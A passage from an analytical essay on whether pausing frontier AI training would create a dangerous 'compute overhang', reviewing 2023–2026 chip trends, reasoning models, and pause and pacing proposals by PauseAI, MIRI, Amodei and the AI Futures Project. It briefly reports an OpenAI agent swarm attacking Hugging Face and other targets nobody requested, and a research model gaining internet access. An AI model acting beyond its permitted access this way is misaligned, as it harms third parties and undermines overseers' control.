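Money was not the main obstacle either. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that by July 2026 the cost of the most expensive known run had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Public estimates still included no billion-dollar run of the kind Stein-Perlman had wondered about in 2023, though a company may have done one without disclosing it.

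Companies seem to have held back from larger training runs because they had better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments to find efficient methods. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted there, said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before paying for a long run. Grok 4 may show why, since it used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 but most assessments did not find it markedly better.

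If this is right, a developer leaving a pause might not immediately do the largest run it could afford. But it would have had years to test its methods in small experiments, and might be more confident about a large run than developers were in 2025.

### The 14 months before Grok 3

After Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 14 months passed before anyone released a model with more training compute. Grok 3 then used seven times as much as Gemini. That was close to Epoch AI's long-run trend, which implied about 20 times GPT-4's compute by that date. On a graph, this looks like a pause followed by full catch-up.

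Capabilities did not jump along with training compute. Grok 3 scored 139 on the capabilities index, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 143 two months earlier. This might suggest that Belrose was wrong about what a sixteenfold increase would do.

The 14 months without a larger model can't show how capabilities would behave after an enforced pause, because nobody had forbidden larger models. Companies were building data centres that they expected to use, and they released many intermediate models for researchers to study. xAI alone then trained a larger model. When a government lifts a ban, all the developers it held back can resume on the same day, and the last models anyone has studied may be years old. OpenAI's self-imposed pauses in 2026 were also too short to show the effects of an enforced pause.

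### Chips improved faster than Belrose assumed

Belrose's figure, that price-performance doubles every two and a half years, matches a study by Epoch AI that put the doubling time at 2.46 years for all graphics processors. The study put it at 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, so her figure already slightly understated how fast the chips that mattered most were improving.

Epoch AI's latest measurement covers the chips that customers bought from 2023 through 2025. Price-performance rose about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes Belrose's figure. The table shows what the difference would mean if budgets stayed constant.

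| Length of pause | Doubling every 2.5 years | Growth of 49% a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 54 times | 22 to 160 times |

The ten-year row is extrapolated from only three years of data, in which progress was very uneven. Price-performance rose just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. It would have improved by about 3% during a six-month pause in 2023, but by about 40% during one that coincided with the move to Blackwell. The overhang that builds up during a short pause therefore depends heavily on when new chips come out.

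The measurement uses manufacturers' advertised peak performance, which can be quite different from real performance. It also comes from a period of enormous demand for AI chips. A long pause might have reduced that demand and slowed the improvement, as Heninger and Stein-Perlman suggested, but these data cannot be used to test that.

### Progress that a limit on training runs could miss

In 2023, people mostly discussed capability as something developers gained by training a larger model from scratch. Since then, reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering have become much more important sources of capability. In reinforcement learning, a trained model attempts problems, and further training makes its successful approaches more likely. Reasoning models use both methods, working through many intermediate steps before they reply.

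OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. For scale, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, before the reasoning models came out, so reasoning may not explain all of it.

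The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a clear example. It made its reasoning model R1 by training an existing model, V3, further:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 138 |

About 18% more training compute raised the score by nearly 7 points. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, used about 50 times as much compute as R1 and scored about the same, given the margins of error. R1 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed R1 even if regulators had counted the compute used for reinforcement learning.

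By April 2026 DeepSeek had roughly matched GPT-5's score with V4-Pro, which was trained with less than half as much compute as GPT-4. Developers might not have got as far under a worldwide limit, however, because DeepSeek could learn from what other companies had achieved with larger models, and a limit would have prevented some of that work.

OpenAI also relied on further training for GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that this is why the model needed less compute than GPT-4.5, and that market pressure gave OpenAI little time to do more. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more total compute again once it had learned to scale up further training. A limit on total training compute would eventually affect such a developer, but a rule that covered only the initial training run would not.

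This weakens the overhang argument in some ways and strengthens it in others. Researchers held to GPT-4's compute could still have studied much better models, including the first reasoning models, so Belrose's "winter" in alignment research looks less likely than it did in 2023. The models trained after the pause would also have been less surprising. But a compute limit would have done less to delay dangerous capabilities, as Byrnes had feared. Developers could also have applied several years of new methods to much larger models as soon as the limit ended.

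A limit on training would not restrict the computation a finished model uses to answer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator could try to cover these gains by limiting capability itself, as a literal reading of the letter would require, but would then have to test each model with as much computation as users could pay for.

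## How participants and campaigns changed their positions, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter but was happy that it existed. He reversed that view in October 2025 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, writing, "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He thought the letter had weakened the 22-word statement on extinction risk that followed two months later, which he considered much better. For years, people had also used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, claiming that the person must have wanted an immediate pause.

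He changed his mind about the letter's symbolic value, which was almost the only value he had seen in it. Overhang was not among his reasons. In 2023 he had thought it hardly applied to a six-month pause, and he did not revisit the question.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in July 2026 that until recently he would have opposed forcing every laboratory to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing so were poor. He did want governments to stop any single laboratory that could not pass safety requirements. After an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he concluded that OpenAI in particular might need to halt until it had fixed severe alignment problems.

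### A prohibition with conditions instead of a date

The statement that prompted Mowshowitz's retraction came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the pause letter. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* contrasts the statement with the 2023 letter, which asked for a specific policy with a clear time frame.

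The signatories did not mention overhang, chips or a compute limit. The overhang from their prohibition would depend on where governments drew the line. Mowshowitz pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own account a reasonable version would barely affect AI development in that time. Developers would keep using the compute they could afford, and no new overhang would build up until a laboratory reached the line, when AI would be at a more dangerous level. The statement's two conditions govern when development may resume, but do not limit how fast it may then proceed.

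Critics raised the other half of the dilemma from 2023, the power needed to enforce a long ban. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that stopping superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that lasted until somebody proved safety. Scott Alexander, who in 2023 had raised overhang as an objection to a pause with a fixed end, defended the statement. He thought it was useful for people to show they cared about a goal before anyone had designed the policy, and he asked why Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

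### PauseAI's answer to Belrose

The campaign group PauseAI responded to the overhang objection in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, which reproduces Belrose's passage about hardware. The group calls this "a serious concern" but adds that there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. In response, it supports pausing relevant hardware improvements too, and it would not let training resume until people know how to build safe AI, including with more advanced chips.

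The first answer removes one of Belrose's premises, that a pause would leave hardware research free. In the second, PauseAI wants to wait for a good enough consensus on how to align AI systems "no matter how powerful they are", which would make a later jump of any size harmless by definition. But the second answer covers only a pause that ends as PauseAI intends, and Barnett and Belrose were worried about one that ends some other way.

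PauseAI acknowledges that politicians might adopt a compromise that is worse than no pause, such as a pause in only one country or a badly enforced treaty. It tries to prevent this by being consistent and clear about what it wants. That might lead to a better initial law, but it would do little to stop a later government from repealing it.

The group also responds to Belrose's argument that researchers need successive models to learn from. The group would let an agency approve some larger training runs if their safety could be assured. But requiring that assurance first would prevent much of the research she had in mind.

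PauseAI's written proposal (2024) asked for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. An international agency would forbid training general models above any of three limits unless their safety could be guaranteed. The limits were 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP, and capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. For the long term, the group suggested limiting hardware improvements and the publication of training methods. It gave a different reason here for the hardware limit, fearing that superintelligence might one day cost only a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer machines, and that nobody could then police it. The limit on publishing methods was partly meant to prevent a sudden jump caused by a discovery, as in the older sense of overhang.

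PauseAI (2026) kept both limits in its April proposal. That version would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one. The veto could slow the restart, though it would apply to deploying a finished system, not to training it.

By then PauseAI was also emphasising preparation more. Its *Building the Pause Button*, part of a 2025 research programme, describes a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI and aims to work out how to implement one. The group still wanted an immediate pause, but it argued that people who thought this premature should want the means to pause later.

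### A treaty that also restricts chips and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went into much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into a monitored facility.

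According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the treaty would also restrict research, including work on more efficient AI chips, ways of manufacturing them, and training methods that need dramatically less compute. This would stop most of what builds up during an ordinary pause. But factories could still make existing kinds of chip under supervision, so the total stock could keep growing.

Scher and colleagues justified the research restrictions by what would happen while the treaty was in force, not by overhang. They cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 running at its advertised speed could do in under five hours. Yudkowsky and Colbourn had wanted governments to keep lowering the compute limit to offset this. MIRI's researchers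 wanted to stop the research, because otherwise regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. They also feared advances that came with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced a sevenfold saving in compute by itself.

| Proposal | Ends when | Limits on chips or methods | Reasons given for those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
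| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months have passed | None | – |
| PauseAI | People know how to build safe AI under democratic control | Both | Overhang; sudden discoveries; cheap training that nobody can police |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | There is scientific consensus and public support | None stated | – |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems | Both | Better methods would weaken the compute limit; some research would undermine verification |

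MIRI's researchers discussed a problem close to overhang when they considered how a country might cheat on a treaty. They conceded that if the chips still exist, a country that breaks the treaty might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories, a violator might need ten years or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and relied on monitoring and enforcement to deter violations.

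The draft also addresses sudden withdrawal. A country must give 12 months' notice, and during that year the other members may act to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. This would help with an orderly withdrawal, but a government that wanted powerful AI to win a war, as in Barnett's example, would be unlikely to wait a year and hand over its chips.

PauseAI's and MIRI's limits are both below the amount of compute developers have already used in training. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as PauseAI's limit allows and 500 times as much as MIRI's. A limit at GPT-4's level would have matched the largest run on record in March 2023, but today it would be far below the largest run. If either PauseAI's or MIRI's limit collapsed after a month, developers could immediately repeat runs far above it. Repeating those runs would not increase capability much,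 because people would still have the existing models. The danger comes from any larger runs that developers could afford.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

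The letter's signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so it could not create an overhang, and its text does not mention one. The tools they requested could affect how a later pause ended. Belrose had thought politicians would never manage a gradual restart. A government that could verify how fast each company was advancing could enforce one, but politicians would still need the patience to do so.

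Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was progress but too soft. He called "pace" a weasel word and would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Ball, who was by then at OpenAI, signed the letter nine months after criticising the superintelligence statement. He said he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it.

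Another supporter, whom Mowshowitz quoted, used to think that slowing down was pointless and that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, he thought that an extra six months might decide how things go. Grace and Barnett had made this case for saving delay until crunch time before such agents existed.

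### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. He argued that nobody could have used the extra time well because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In 2023, Barnett and Belrose had also argued that safety research depends on advanced models, but the alignment researchers Alexander consulted said that GPT-4 gave them plenty to do.

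By September 2026, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei continued to reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers could build it safely. None of these reasons relies on overhang, and the first two resemble what Cowen and Ng had said about the pause letter.

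One of his November proposals was a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. This would delay one use of a finished model without limiting anyone's training compute. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, the newest model would have about 1.3 to 1.4 times the effective compute of the models that researchers could use to build its successors. Because the wait stays the same length however long the rule is in force, dropping the rule suddenly would close only that gap, whereas the gap under a fixed compute limit grows every year.

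Writing for the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) estimated the rule's effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in models, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic had committed to try would, if used throughout the same period, delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

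Lifland also modelled the effect of delaying a pretraining run (the initial training of a model on a large dataset) by six weeks while other research continued. In his model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. On this estimate, developers would recover more than 90% of the lost time without an unusually large run, because the most important research would have continued. A pause limited to large training runs, as the letter proposed, might therefore gain much less time in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

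Lifland wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China appeared determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan aims for a gradual restart, but competition with China would determine how gradual.

### Capping the share of compute used for research

In 2023, Thomas Larsen was not advocating a pause, and he expected companies to start much larger training runs if one ended with nothing else changed. By November 2026 he was at the AI Futures Project. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that companies disclose how they use their computing power and move much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay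 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They intended governments to use that year to adopt a more durable measure, such as MIRI's treaty.

In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and has to cut this to 15%. If the cap later lapsed, the company could multiply its research compute by about four by moving chips back to research. This could happen quickly because the chips would already be installed and running, although customers would lose service. The gap would remain about fourfold even if the cap lasted for years, because a company that doubled its total compute could also double its research compute. Under a fixed limit on research compute, doubling total compute would double the gap.

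### Halts at a single company

OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

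These halts are too short to test the overhang objection. If the size of affordable training runs were growing fourfold a year, an 11-day halt would open a gap of about 4% and a two-week halt about 5%. Outside estimates of training compute are too imprecise to reveal a catch-up of that size. The halts also did not remove the models people were already studying.

Faster progress at OpenAI afterwards would also have several possible explanations. If Amodei was right about the summer, AI was already speeding up across the industry. Slower progress would be just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI introduced new safeguards around the same time, including training without live internet access and reviews before a model moves to wider use. Rivals kept working throughout, so the world's most advanced AI could keep improving while OpenAI made no progress.

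Some people wanted a company to pause alone for longer, partly to persuade others to follow. Alexander argued against unilateral pauses in *Against SURA* on LessWrong. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading laboratory stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Irving also argued that it would not necessarily be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others did, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

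Overhang is a fairly weak objection to a pause by a single company. If no others follow, the pause ends before much capacity has built up, and the company returns to a field that has advanced in the meantime. If others do follow, a general pause is starting, and how it ends becomes important.

### Overhang while an agreement lasts

Opponents of a pause were still using the objection in 2026. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* lists the policy writer Anton Leicht's reasons for thinking AI was going well, including "minimal compute overhang", competition between several developers, and democracies' control of the chip supply chain. It interprets Leicht as treating a pause like a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which is a bad bet when the present one is better than average. Whether the overhang was minimal depends on how the term is defined, because companies were already training models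 with far less compute than their data centres could supply.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still considered it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. But he thought pacing seemed different, because governments would choose a speed, going faster when they were comfortable with security and slower when institutions could not keep up. He complained that nobody had yet defined pacing in practice.

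Supporters of a slowdown also raised overhang. In July, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the group nevertheless warned that AI might advance extremely quickly after a pact between countries lapsed, because developers would have spare compute to use. It also cites Bostrom as listing overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

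Unused compute might also endanger an agreement before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Compute keeps growing while both sides comply, so after 24 months the follower would need only 5.74 months. This catch-up time is also the time available to discover a violation and respond, and in this example it falls below the critical value after 18.9 months. An agreement that was safe when governments signed it could therefore become unstable without anyone breaking it, unless inspections improved or the supply of compute stopped growing. This gives governments a reason to restrict chips even if they never intend to lift the pause.

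*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how a pause changes total risk when the laboratory can catch up afterwards:

change in risk = risk while waiting − risk avoided by spending less time at later stages

The first term is the danger of holding a model at its current level during the pause. The second arises because the laboratory resumes with more compute and passes through later, more dangerous stages sooner. In the paper's example, a pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers total risk and a later one raises it, because waiting is more dangerous with a more capable model. This seems to favour an early pause over one saved for crunch time, but the calculation leaves out any benefit from what researchers learn during the pause, which was the main reason for saving it until then.

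The result also depends on how the risk of each advance changes with speed. A laboratory that moves twice as fast takes each step in half the time. If this doubles the monthly risk, the total risk of each step is unchanged and catching up does no harm. But if it quadruples the monthly risk, each step becomes twice as dangerous, and a pause that saves time at the later stages can still make things worse. Barnett and Belrose had in effect assumed something like the second case, since they expected researchers to miss faults they would have found at a slower pace.
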